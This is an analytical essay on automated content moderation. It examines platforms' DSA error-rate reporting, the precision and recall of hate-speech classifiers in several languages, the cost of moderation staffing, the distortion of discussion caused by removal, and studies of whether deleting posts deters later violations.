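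Facebook objected that the leaked estimates counted only posts its software had removed and left out other measures, such as demotion. The Wall Street Journal, which reported the documents, described the 3–5% as a share of hate speech views, not posts. These qualifications are reasonable, but demotion would have to account for a very large amount of hate speech to bring the figure near 97%. The estimates are also five years old, and Meta has since changed its rules and software.

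Measures of speed have the same flaw. TikTok removed 93.4% of the videos it flagged in late 2025 within 24 hours of posting, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Videos that TikTok never flagged have no removal time, so they don't lower the percentage.

### Error rates under EU law

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report, in the European Commission's summary, "the accuracy and rate of error" of their automated moderation. The Act doesn't define accuracy, so platforms could report very different figures. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argued that the purpose of the law justifies interpreting "accuracy" as precision and recall, because plain accuracy is unsuitable when violations are rare.

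Platforms at first chose their own measures. TikTok (2025) reported an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. For the same period, Meta reported an overturn rate (the share of automated actions it later reversed) of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For ordinary Facebook content, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, and was 10.7% in English. The rate for every language was above the combined rate, probably because the latter includes other kinds of action, such as the very large number of disabled accounts.

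Meta calls the overturn rate only approximate, since it includes reversals that didn't correct an error and misses errors that were never reversed. A language may also have a high rate because its speakers appeal more often or because reviewers handle their appeals more carefully. The success rate of appeals is just as hard to interpret. In Meta's EU figures, restored posts equal about 12% of complaints for hateful conduct, 17% for bullying and 55% for nudity. The gap between hate and nudity may arise because the software is better at recognising hate, or because the people who decide appeals repeat the original mistake more often when a post quotes a slur.

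Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, gives an example of what outsiders can learn from appeals. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity roughly doubled within a quarter to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful ones more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was removing more harmless pictures, but it can't show how many, because some groups are much more inclined to appeal than others. Davy, who used to work on trust and safety data at Canva, wants the law to require platforms to report precision and recall.

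The common reporting templates that came into force in July 2025 do include both. Trujillo and colleagues collected the first results, which cover automated moderation in the second half of 2025. YouTube's row covers users' content but not advertisements.

| Platform | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 96% | 93% |
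| Snapchat | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube | 86% | 0.15% |

The recall column almost certainly mixes different quantities. TikTok's recall, 93.8%, equals the share of violating content that its systems handled without human review. Its precision equals the share of those decisions later confirmed, which Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* gives as 97.6%. If the 93.8% is a share of the violations that TikTok found, it measures how much of the moderation was automatic and excludes violations that nobody found.

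X's figures are also hard to believe as measures of everything on the site. They would mean that its software missed about one violation in 74 and hardly ever flagged a harmless post. On the same platform, Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall for hate speech. X's figures cover all its rules, including those against spam, which is easier to detect than hate speech, and this may partly explain the difference. X may also have tested its software mainly on violations it already knew about.

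Facebook's 52% is worse than most of the other figures but may be more accurate. Facebook's 96% precision is higher than its worldwide 90% because it covers only automated decisions in the EU, while the worldwide figure includes human decisions. The templates also require a breakdown by language, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

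### Which error is worse

Even with better figures on how many mistakes of each kind it makes, a platform would still have to decide how much each kind matters. People who see removal as a punishment tend to give more weight to wrongful removals. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Counting a wrongful removal as ten times as bad as a missed abusive post gives a threshold of 0.91. Classifiers misclassify some dialects and some descriptions of racism more often than other posts, so wrongful removals disproportionately affect members of groups that the rules are supposed to protect.

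Those who favour acting despite errors reply that missed abuse also harms innocent people. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2024) reviews research showing that abuse can lower people's well-being and drive them out of discussions, especially minorities. A platform that leaves abuse up to protect speech may therefore lose the speech of those who leave. The paper also cites studies that link hateful posts to violence offline. Another argument for acting is that a platform can restore a post it wrongly removed, but users can't unread a threat. This argument depends on how well the appeals system works, since a video about a demonstration is of little use if it is restored a week after the event.

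Habibi and colleagues themselves measured a cost of removal that would remain even if the classifier made no mistakes. Some subjects make people angrier than others, so deleting toxic posts also thins out discussion of those subjects. The researchers took 5 million political tweets from a representative sample of American users and simulated the removal of all those above a given Perspective score. A language model turned each tweet into a list of 768 numbers, which places tweets with similar meanings close together. The researchers then compared the collection before and after removal using the Bhattacharyya distance, whose standard form is

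*D* = ⅛(μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln[det Σ ÷ √(det Σ₁ × det Σ₂)].

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average positions of the tweets before and after. Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how widely the tweets spread around those averages, and Σ is the mean of Σ₁ and Σ₂. The first term measures the shift in the average tweet, and the second measures the change in the spread.

Removing tweets that scored above 0.8, about 3% of the total, changed the collection as much as deleting four of its 67 topics at random, which removed 6% of the tweets. Deleting the same number of tweets at random had no visible effect. About 96% of the change was a reduction in spread, so the range of discussion narrowed while the average tweet stayed much the same. The most affected tweets included insults to politicians and tweets about racism, Donald Trump and the Black Lives Matter movement. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would have removed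 about 10% of tweets and distorted the discussion further.

Habibi and colleagues tested whether the measure was only picking up the loss of rude words. They mathematically removed the part of each tweet's position that was related to its toxicity, and the distortion remained. They also had a language model rewrite toxic tweets politely instead of deleting them, which reduced the distortion. As a policy, however, rewriting can lose a tweet's meaning or preserve its hateful content. One tweet in their examples accused the prophet Muhammad of specific crimes, and the polite version said only that people had described him in various ways. The rewritten version of an antisemitic tweet kept a hashtag celebrating Hitler.

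Removing a racist conspiracy theory adds to the distance in the same way as removing an angry argument about policing. Correct removals and Perspective's mistakes also count alike, and some of the removed tweets about racism were probably by people describing their own experience. The simulation also leaves out how people would react. If removing abuse brought back users who had been driven away, the range of discussion might widen again.

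Even so, Habibi and colleagues make a good case for measuring lost discussion. They draw on an economic theory of how people divide their effort between several goals when only some can be measured. If a regulator can count the hateful posts a platform leaves up but can't measure lost discussion, the platform has a reason to set its thresholds too low. The finding matters most for heated political insults, which often express an opinion along with the abuse, and it is a reason to use a high threshold or a milder action than removal for them. It matters little for threats against private individuals, since deleting such a threat takes almost nothing out of public debate.

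## How classifiers perform on a real day of posts

Tonneau and colleagues estimated prevalence from a labelled sample of one day's tweets. They also used the sample to test several classifiers, check which hateful tweets had disappeared five months later, and simulate how much hate a larger moderation staff could have stopped people from seeing.

### The sample and its labels

The researchers started with all 375 million public tweets and retweets posted in the 24 hours to the afternoon of 21 September 2022. They excluded retweets and drew 30,000 tweets at random in each of eight languages. They drew another 15,000 per language, with each tweet's chance of selection proportional to the likes, replies and shares it had received within about ten minutes of posting. They also drew the same two samples for the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya, for a total of 540,000 tweets.

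Three native speakers read each tweet and labeled it hateful, offensive or neutral, following Twitter's policy at the time. A hateful tweet attacked a protected group or incited violence against one. An offensive tweet contained insults or profanity but did not target such a group, so the policy allowed it. The bus lane comment would count as offensive. The researchers hid four known violations in every batch of 2,500 tweets, and an annotator who failed to spot them had to relabel the whole batch.

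The annotators still disagreed often. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50 overall and ranged from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish. The lead author then reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful, so the final labels depend partly on one person's reading of the policy. The random samples are also known as the HateDay dataset, so results published under that name do not independently confirm this study.

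### What had disappeared five months later

When the researchers looked up the tweets again in February 2023, 144 of the 706 hateful tweets (20.4%) in the random samples for the eight languages were gone. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind 8.6% of the hateful tweets. Another 11.8% had disappeared individually, and the data don't show whether Twitter or the users who posted them deleted them. Twitter therefore removed between 8.6% and 20.4% of the hateful tweets.

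Harmless tweets also disappear, and after allowing for language and a few features of the tweets, Tonneau and colleagues found that hateful tweets were about three percentage points more likely to have gone than neutral ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Violent hateful tweets were not visibly more likely to have gone than other hateful tweets, with 12 of 60, or 20%, missing. With so few tweets, the true rate could be from 12% to 32%, so Twitter may have treated violent hate somewhat more strictly. Even so, it left most of the violent tweets up, including one that called Muslims pigs and urged readers to hunt them.

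Twitter also did not focus its removals on tweets with a large audience or on the clearest violations. Tweets that attracted more engagement in the first ten minutes were no more likely to be removed. The removal rate was 20.4% for hateful tweets that all three annotators had called hateful and 21.3% for those that only one had.

Twitter was much stricter with other material. About 56% of scam tweets and 50% of tweets with adult content were no longer available, mostly because Twitter had suspended the accounts. Scammers often run automated accounts, which software can detect without analysing what they post. But when the researchers controlled for account features such as account age, follower count and posting rate, the gap between scams and neutral tweets shrank by only about a quarter.

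Twitter did act against some hate. In the four country samples, hateful tweets were five or six percentage points more likely to be gone than neutral ones, a statistically significant difference. After accounting for users' other tweets that day, posting a hateful tweet was associated with 1.7 times the odds of suspension, compared with 4.6 times for scams and adult content. The combined figures for all eight languages partly hide this because Twitter suspended so many Arabic accounts for other reasons. It suspended 12% of the Arabic users whose sampled tweet was hateful and 27% of the rest.

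Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, in the middle of the five months, and the new management later reinstated many suspended accounts. The reinstatements barely affect the results, because only 31 authors in the data were known to have been reinstated and none of their sampled tweets was hateful.

Twitter could also have deleted hateful tweets in the ten minutes before collection. To test this, the researchers searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases that call outright for killing Jews, Muslims or Black people. They found 90 matches, of which five were actual calls for violence, and concluded that Twitter removed little in those first minutes. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how many similar tweets Twitter had already deleted. The search is better evidence about phrase filters. A filter that deleted all 90 tweets would have been wrong about 85 of them, even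 though hate speech is rarely more explicit than these phrases.

### Detection in eight languages

Tonneau and colleagues tested Perspective, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and up to five popular open models per language, without training any of them on the new tweets. Among the models that return a score, Perspective's score for attacks on identity did best in all eight languages.

They compared these models by average precision. With the tweets sorted from highest to lowest score, the precision at each hateful tweet is the share of tweets up to and including it that are hateful, and average precision is the mean of these values. If the only three hateful tweets are in positions 1, 4 and 10, the precisions are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, which average 0.6. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random one gets roughly the prevalence, about 0.003 here.

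| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Gone after five months | Best average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 20% | 0.31 |
| Turkish | 151 | 23% | 0.02 |
| Spanish | 97 | 18% | 0.28 |
| Arabic | 76 | 22% | 0.08 |
| German | 74 | 16% | 0.12 |
| English | 58 | 26% | 0.11 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 24% | 0.08 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 9% | 0.21 |

An average precision of 0.11 is far better than chance but too low for automatic removal of most hate. Someone working down the English list would find that, on average, only about one in nine of the tweets they had read were hateful. Scores were higher for French and Spanish than for English, even though English has the most training data. The Turkish scores were close to useless. The differences between the removal rates are less reliable than they look, because the rates are based on so few tweets. The 9% for Portuguese, for example, is three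 tweets out of 32.

GPT-5.1, which returned only a yes or no, caught a large share of the hateful tweets but wrongly flagged so many others that its precision was very low. The other models showed the same trade-off between precision and recall at every threshold.

The test was somewhat unfair to GPT-5.1. The researchers used one prompt with no labelled examples and asked for a single-digit answer. They told the model to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, while the annotators' definition required a direct attack or incitement to violence. Some of its false positives may therefore have fitted the prompt but not the labels. Gligorić and colleagues cut GPT-4's false positives by more than four-fifths by rewriting its instructions, so a prompt closer to Twitter's policy might have raised precision considerably. Stronger models have also come out since.

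The choice of model also matters. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave identical content to seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Perspective. *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, reports that some systems flagged posts that others accepted, and that the disagreements were larger for some demographic groups than for others. The test didn't use a representative sample, so it can't show which system would be most precise on a real platform.

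### Offensive tweets that attack no group

The classifiers' most common mistake was to give high scores to tweets that were offensive but not hateful. These tweets made up an average of 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% across the languages, and they often outnumbered the hateful ones. Most of the other errors involved tweets that quoted or mentioned hate, or whose meaning depended on context or spelling.

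Some of these errors are unavoidable. Only 0.19% of English tweets were hateful, so even a perfect ranking would fill 62% of the top 0.5% with other tweets. But these models also ranked some offensive tweets above hateful ones, which a perfect ranking would not do.

A study of Nigerian Twitter helps explain why this problem does not show up in laboratory tests. In *NAIJAHATE*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) labelled 30,000 random tweets by Nigerian users and found that 0.16% were hateful and 1.6% were offensive, or ten offensive tweets for every hateful one. They also built a training set the usual way, by searching for slurs and the names of groups that often face abuse. In that set, 33% of tweets were hateful and 17% were offensive, or about one offensive tweet for every two hateful ones.

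Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful tweets, wrongly flags 10% of offensive ones and never flags a neutral one. Its precision would be 94% on the keyword set and 44% on the random tweets.

Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues trained a model on American posts. Its average precision was 84% on held-out posts from the same collection but 0.6% on random Nigerian tweets, compared with 3.1% for GPT-3.5 and 4.3% for Perspective. Their model wrongly gave very high scores to a Hausa phrase meaning "How are you", which contains a word spelled like an English slur for Jews.

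Training on about 4,000 Nigerian tweets, many of which the researchers chose with help from earlier versions of a model, raised the best result to 34%. This is a large gain from little labelling, but the same models scored 83–90% on the two less realistic test sets. No threshold gave both precision and recall above 50% on the random tweets.

Even the 34% may not hold on other samples. For Nigeria, the 2026 study tested a World Bank model for hate on Nigerian Twitter, apparently one of those from the earlier project. Perspective scored higher than that model, with an average precision of only 0.05. The two random samples contained 49 and 51 hateful tweets, so how the models ranked a few tweets could explain part of the difference. Hate on one September day may also have differed from hate in the earlier sample, which covered 16 years.

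### Working down the ranking

The same scores are more useful for triage, but reviewing only the top-scoring posts still misses many hateful ones. In the eight-language study, half of the hateful tweets fell outside the top 3.2% of scores. They were scattered through the remaining 96.8%, where on average only about one tweet in 670 was hateful.

In the Nigerian study, the returns from reviewing more tweets diminish quickly. Nigerian users posted about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023. Moderators would find 60% of the hateful tweets by reviewing the highest-scoring 1%, and 76% by reviewing the highest-scoring 10%.

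| Tweets reviewed per day | Hateful tweets found | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9,200 (top 1%) | about 880 | 12 |
| 92,000 (top 10%) | about 1,120 | 115 |

The last column assumes that one person checks each tweet and that each reviewer checks 100 an hour for eight hours. The first 12 reviewers would find about one hateful tweet in every ten they read, while the next 103 would find about one in every 350. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues consider a team of 12 feasible for Nigeria, but point out that reviewing even 1% of posts would cost a larger community a substantial amount.

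### A simulated review team

Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a team for all eight languages. The number of tweets it can review each day is

moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day ÷ reviewers per tweet.

The study assumed that each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and that three moderators independently review each tweet, so each moderator adds capacity for about 267 tweets a day. Three is a cautious assumption because companies usually have one person check a post.

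Their main aim was to reduce exposure to hate, which they measured by the likes, replies and shares that hateful tweets had received about ten minutes after posting. They ranked tweets for review by

hatefulness score × log(1 + early engagement).

A tweet that scores 0.3 and has 50 interactions gets a value of 1.18, while one that scores 0.9 and has two interactions gets 0.99. A tweet with no interactions gets zero, however hateful it is. The logarithm keeps a few viral tweets from dominating the queue.

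This ranking works well because a small share of hateful tweets gets most of the engagement. About two-thirds of hateful tweets had no engagement after ten minutes, and the top 11% had 80% of the engagement. A team that finds those few tweets can prevent most of the measured exposure while leaving most hateful tweets up.

The researchers estimated how many moderators Twitter had from the numbers it reported to the EU for August to October 2023. They assumed that moderators spent 31% of their time on hate speech, the same as its share of X's manual moderation decisions in 2024. A team of this size would have prevented 24.5% of exposure on average across the six languages with reported numbers. The reduction was meaningful in English, French and German but close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Twitter cut its staff after September 2022, so the team in place on the day of the tweets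 could probably have prevented more exposure.

### The cost of preventing 80% of exposure

Preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages would take 21,665 moderators. The researchers assumed moderators would be paid $20 an hour for English and wages with the same local purchasing power elsewhere, such as $15.15 in Germany and $4.53 in Egypt. At those wages, the moderators would cost about $400 million a year, or 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

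| Review method | English | German | All eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, 100 tweets an hour | 1.3% of revenue | $20.7 million | 7.9% of revenue |
| One reviewer, 100 tweets an hour | 0.4% | $6.9 million | 2.6% |
| One reviewer, 200 tweets an hour | 0.2% | $3.4 million | 1.3% |

For English, the relevant penalty is the maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act, 10% of worldwide revenue. For German, it is the maximum fine under the German law that applied in 2022, €50 million (then about $52.5 million). Even the most expensive method costs much less than either fine. The English cost figure also covers English tweets from the whole world, although the British law concerns only users in Britain.

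The cost for all eight languages is above the 6% maximum fine under the EU's Digital Services Act, and it was below 10% in only 82% of the study's resampled estimates. Most of this cost comes from languages where detection is poor, especially Arabic and Turkish. Based on the study's wages, English would need roughly 1,100 of the 21,665 moderators and German about 470.

Finding 80% of hateful tweets, including those that nobody engages with, would cost 16.6% of revenue across the eight languages. In German it would cost $13.6 million, which is oddly less than preventing 80% of exposure. But the two estimates come from different samples, and the margin of error on the German exposure figure runs from $8 million to $30 million, so preventing exposure could easily cost less.

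These costs cover only the wages for reviewing text. They leave out managers, training and offices. Images and videos take longer to review.

### Money or technology

Tonneau and colleagues argue that technical limits alone can't explain why so much hate stays online, and that platforms also choose how much to spend on moderation. Comparing the cost of moderation with fines supports this only in part, because a company pays moderators every year but pays a fine only if a regulator finds a serious failure, and the fine may be well below the maximum. If a platform had a one-in-ten chance each year of a fine of 10% of revenue, the expected fine would be 1% of revenue, less than the 1.3% that English moderation would cost. A platform that considered only fines might rationally leave the hate up. The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against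 X, in December 2025.

The simulation also assumes that moderators act in time. It ranks tweets by their engagement in the first ten minutes and then counts that engagement as prevented, although it has to happen before the tweets can be ranked. This is reasonable if early engagement predicts later engagement and moderators get to the tweet almost at once. Suppose a hateful tweet gets ten interactions in its first ten minutes, 60 more over the next six hours and 30 after that. Review right after the first ten minutes would prevent 90 of the 100 interactions, while review six hours later would prevent only 30.

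Human error is a larger problem. The simulation assumes that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they see, but the study's own annotators often didn't. For 423 of the hateful tweets, the study reports how many of the three annotators had originally called it hateful. All three had done so for 103 tweets, two for 151 and only one for 169. If removal required two votes out of three, reviewers as good as these annotators would have left up the 169 tweets with one vote, or 40% of the total. An 80% reduction in exposure would then shrink to about 48%, assuming that disputed tweets attract as much engagement as the others. Removing tweets on a single vote would catch more hate but also remove more harmless tweets, and the simulation doesn't count harmless removals.

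Other assumptions make the task look harder than it would be for a platform. The researchers used public models without training them on Twitter's data, while a platform can train on its own moderators' decisions and use information about the account and the conversation. A better ranking reduces the number of tweets people have to read, so a platform could spend some of the money on labelling and training instead of more reviewers.

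The case that Twitter could have done much more is therefore strong for English, French and German. Preventing 80% of exposure in French and German together would cost 0.8% of revenue, and the company could still afford several times as much if delays and disagreements made the work harder. In Turkish, the best available scores were barely better than chance, so hiring people to read the highest-scoring tweets would be an expensive way to find hate. The first step there would be to build a better classifier.

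## Whether deleting posts changes what people write next

Tonneau and colleagues assumed in their simulation that people would write the same tweets however many the platform deleted. A filter would reduce abuse by more than its recall if deletion discourages people from writing more of it, and by less if deletion provokes them.

### Why random deletion is rare

The most reliable test would be for a platform to delete a random half of the comments its classifier marks for deletion, then compare what the two groups of users write afterwards. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) explain in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* that this is difficult because the platform would have to leave up content that may hurt people, and malicious users could exploit the gaps in moderation. Outsiders can't easily study removals either, because platforms publish removal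 data only as totals, as Grüning and Katsaros (2026) point out in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*.

Simpler comparisons are misleading. People whose comments get deleted tend to write more abuse than other users both before and after the deletion, so comparing the two groups doesn't show what deletion does. Comparing the same author before and after a deletion is also misleading, because people write their worst comments on bad days, and a bad day is usually followed by a calmer one. Suppose a football fan posts one threat a month, whenever the team loses badly. The fan would probably post none in the week after each threat, so deleting the threat would seem to work even if it had no effect.

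### Comments on either side of a threshold

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used Facebook's moderation thresholds as a substitute for random assignment. They studied 412 million public comments and posts written in English by 1.3 million adult US users between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, except from users who had changed their default settings to show all comments. It immediately deleted comments that scored above a second, higher threshold and warned the people who wrote them.

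Suppose the deletion threshold was 0.90. A comment that scored 0.901 would be much like one that scored 0.899, but Facebook would delete the first and only hide the second. If people who posted just above the threshold then behave differently from people who posted just below it, the deletion is the likely cause. Researchers call this design regression discontinuity because they look for a sudden jump in later behaviour at the threshold.

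In practice, the threshold only changed the chance of deletion. Facebook deleted some comments below it after users reported them, and other systems spared some comments above it. The researchers therefore used a "fuzzy" version of the design, which divides one jump by another:

effect of a deletion = jump in later violations ÷ jump in the share of comments deleted.

Suppose Facebook deletes 10% of comments just below the threshold and 60% of those just above it. Suppose also that people whose comments fall just below it later commit 0.30 violations on average, while those just above it commit 0.25. Crossing the threshold then lowers average later violations by 0.05 and raises the share of comments deleted by 0.5, so each extra deletion prevents 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.10 violations. This assumes that crossing the threshold affects people only by making deletion more likely.

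Very few comments score almost exactly at the threshold, so the researchers started with those within 0.05 of it and gave closer ones more weight. A comment's weight is 1 − *d*/*h*, where *d* is its distance from the threshold and *h* is the distance at which the weight reaches zero. If *h* is 0.05, a comment 0.01 away has a weight of 0.8 and one 0.04 away has a weight of 0.2. A larger *h* includes more comments, but those on either side of the threshold are then less alike.

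Horta Ribeiro and colleagues checked the design by running the same analysis on the period before each comment. A deletion can't affect earlier behavior, so a jump in that period would have meant that the two groups already differed. None of the 48 estimates was statistically significant. The scores also didn't bunch just below either threshold, as they might have if users had learned to word their comments to stay under it.

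### What followed a deletion on Facebook

The table shows the estimated effect of one deletion, with 95% confidence intervals. A violation here is a later comment that Facebook hid or deleted. First-time offenders had no recent violation and received only a warning. Repeat offenders also lost the right to post for 24 hours, and the follow-up excludes those hours.

| | Later violations | Later comments |
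|---|---|---|
| First-time offenders, 7 days | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
| First-time offenders, 28 days | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092) | −2.0 (−10.1 to 6.1) |
| Repeat offenders, 7 days | −0.107 (−0.187 to −0.027) | −3.4 (−8.4 to 1.6) |
| Repeat offenders, 28 days | −0.277 (−0.483 to −0.072) | −9.8 (−42.0 to 22.3) |
| Threads with up to 20 earlier comments | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) |
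| The same threads, without the author | −0.88 (−1.53 to −0.22) | −7.4 (−13.4 to −1.4) |
| Longer threads | 2.3 (−3.0 to 7.6) | 43 (−83 to 169) |

Deletion had large effects. First-time offenders just below the threshold averaged 0.23 violations and 13 comments in the following week, so a deletion roughly halved their violations and cut their commenting by about a third. Short threads just below the threshold went on to average 1.5 violations and 27.7 comments, and a deletion reduced the violations by 63%. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on authors or threads.

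Deletion had no significant effect in longer threads. This may be because readers are less likely to notice any one comment there. But the data included far fewer long threads, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a benefit as large as the one in short threads.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion had a lasting effect on rule-breaking but only a temporary one on commenting. The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker than it looks, because the figures are running totals. A deletion prevented 0.117 violations in the first week and 0.192 over four weeks, so about 60% of the estimated benefit came in the first week, and given the margins of error, nearly all of it could have. The estimated reduction in comments also fell from 4.6 over the first week to 2.0 over four weeks, which should happen only if users later wrote more than they otherwise would have. They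 may have done so, or the smaller four-week sample may have given a less accurate estimate.

The fall among other people in short threads is more surprising, since Facebook gave them no sign that it had deleted anything. The researchers suggest that rule-breaking is contagious and that deletion stops conversations from derailing. But Facebook had already hidden the comments just below the deletion threshold from most readers, so deleting a comment made it only a little less visible. Another explanation is that the warned author left the thread or calmed down, which gave the others less to answer. The estimates fit this explanation, since the author seems to account for much of the fall in comments, but the study can't separate the two explanations.

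### Less posting or cleaner posting

A deletion could reduce violations by making people write less or take more care. The averages for first-time offenders roughly show how much each effect contributed in the first week.

Without a deletion, authors committed an average of 0.23 violations in 13 comments, a rate of 1.8%. With one, they committed about 0.113 in 8.4 comments, a rate of 1.3%. If they had written 35% fewer comments but broken the rules at the old rate, violations would have fallen by 0.08. The actual fall was 0.117, so fewer comments account for about 70% of it and the lower violation rate for the rest. This split depends on which change is calculated first, and starting with the rate makes each account for about half. By the same method, fewer comments account for between half and three-quarters of the fall in short threads.

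Over four weeks, violations seem to fall more because people break the rules less often per comment than because they comment less. If commenters just below the threshold had kept up their first week's pace, they would have committed 0.92 violations in 52 comments. On that assumption, a deletion reduced violations by 21% and comments by only 4%. But the confidence interval for comments extends to a drop of about ten, or 19%, which would explain nearly all of the drop in violations.

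The loss of ordinary comments is a drawback. In the first week, users wrote roughly 38 fewer comments that Facebook had no objection to for each violation prevented. Some of those comments were surely part of the same quarrels, and readers may not have missed them. A platform that worries about lost discussion, as Habibi and colleagues do, should still count them.

Deleting comments also prevents few later violations compared with the number of comments removed. Over the next four weeks, every 100 deletions prevent about 20 further violations by first-time offenders, or just over 25 by repeat offenders. Deterrence alone would rarely justify deleting a comment that was probably harmless.

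### Limits of the Facebook study

The estimates apply only to comments near the deletion threshold. Someone who posts an unmistakable threat, with a score far above it, may react differently. Of the comments Facebook deletes, those near the threshold are also the most likely to be harmless. The researchers didn't look at individual comments, so they couldn't compare people Facebook had punished rightly with those it had punished wrongly. But the estimates' narrow range matters less to a platform considering a small change to its threshold, because the change would affect only comments in that range. Meta may have lost some of this deterrent effect when it raised its thresholds in 2025.

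The study also can't separate the effect of deleting a comment from the effect of the message that came with it. Facebook told commenters that their comment broke its policy and threatened or imposed a restriction. Grüning and Katsaros point out that Facebook hid comments without any such notice, which may be why hiding them changed nothing. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also cite research on Reddit in which explaining removals to users reduced later rule-breaking. Deleting comments silently may therefore not have the same effect.

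Facebook hid comments that scored just below the deletion threshold, so the study compares deleting a comment with hiding it, not with leaving it fully visible. The researchers think this may make deletion look less effective than it is. The results suggest that any such error is small, because hiding had no measurable effect at its own, lower threshold, but hiding may have a different effect on comments with higher scores.

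Justin Cheng, one of the three authors, worked at Meta, and Facebook had given money to Robert West's laboratory. Meta had an interest in showing that its moderation works, but the paper reports that hiding comments had no effect, a result a company would be unlikely to advertise. Still, an independent team would need the scores of individual comments to repeat the analysis, which platforms rarely release.

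The classifier detected violence and incitement, and the sample contained only American users writing in English. People may react differently to having a threat deleted than to having an insult or a slur deleted, so the result is only indirect evidence about toxicity and hate speech.

### Counting violations with the filter's own judgments

The study's most serious weakness is that the same Facebook moderation system punished users and counted their later violations. If users learned to avoid the filter, their behavior would appear to have improved.

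Suppose a group of users writes 400 threats in a week and the system catches half of them, recording 200 violations. If the users respond to deletions by writing only 200 threats, the system, still catching half, records 100. If they still write 400 but misspell or disguise them so that the system catches only a quarter, it also records 100. The count alone therefore can't show whether users wrote fewer threats or made them harder to detect.

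The count can also fall when people who never threatened anyone change their wording. Someone whose comment "I'll kill my brother if he's eaten the last slice" is deleted may learn to avoid the word "kill". The study would then record a drop in violations when the system had only made fewer mistakes.

Rewording can't explain the whole effect on Facebook. In the first week, people whose comments were deleted wrote about a third fewer comments, and disguised threats would still have counted as comments. Unless they gave up only harmless comments, they must also have written fewer threats. Rewording could explain the lower rate of violations per comment. The four-week result is more doubtful because by then there was no clear drop in commenting, so the evidence for better behaviour rests almost entirely on the system's own count of violations. The behaviour of other participants in short threads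 is some evidence of a real change, since they received no warning and had no new reason to disguise anything.

Researchers could settle the question by having people label a random sample of what authors on each side of the threshold wrote next, without knowing which side each comment came from. At a violation rate of 1.8%, they would need about 5,600 comments from one group to find 100 violations. A company with thousands of reviewers could manage that. A second classifier, built separately from the first, would require less labor but might miss the same disguised abuse.

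### Randomly reported tweets

In *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) ran a randomized experiment without Twitter's help. This was possible because anyone could report a tweet, and a report made Twitter more likely to act. Over two months in the summer of 2020, an algorithm collected 6,148 tweets, each from a different user. About 98% contained a slur about disability, and the rest contained a term used to deny the Holocaust. Jiménez-Durán reported a random half of the tweets for hateful conduct.

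Within three weeks, Twitter had removed 3.5% of the reported tweets and 2.1% of the others. The two groups of users behaved similarly. Users whose tweets were reported spent 7.5% more time on Twitter, judging by their tweets and likes, and the share of their tweets with a Perspective score above 0.8 was about 2% lower, but either difference could easily be due to chance. Their share of hateful tweets was lower in the first few days after a report, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the three weeks.

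The experiment has two advantages over the Facebook study: the reported tweets were chosen at random, and a classifier that played no part in Twitter's enforcement measured the outcome. But it is a very weak test of removal, because reporting led Twitter to remove only 14 more of every 1,000 reported tweets than it otherwise would have. Even if all 14 users had stopped posting hate, the total for the whole group would have fallen by only about 1.4%, too little for the experiment to distinguish from no effect.

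Twitter also imposed some penalties that the experiment couldn't observe directly. It told Jiménez-Durán that 270 of the 3,074 accounts in the reported group had broken its rules, but 114 of those showed no visible penalty. Jiménez-Durán writes in *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (ProMarket, 2022) that Twitter had probably locked some accounts temporarily. So the reports affected more users than the removals suggest. But even if the reports had caused all 270 penalties, and the penalties had halved those users' hate, the group's average would have fallen by less than 5%.

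Reporting did seem to affect the people who received the tweets. Most of the tweets were replies, and reporting one increased the time that the person it replied to spent on Twitter by an estimated ten minutes a week, or 10% (p = 0.028). For tweets that human annotators classed as attacks, the increase was 13 minutes, or 13.4% (p = 0.008). Both increases were statistically significant. People may well use a site more when it acts against someone who insulted them, and recipients could have seen that Twitter had acted because it replaced removed tweets with a public notice.

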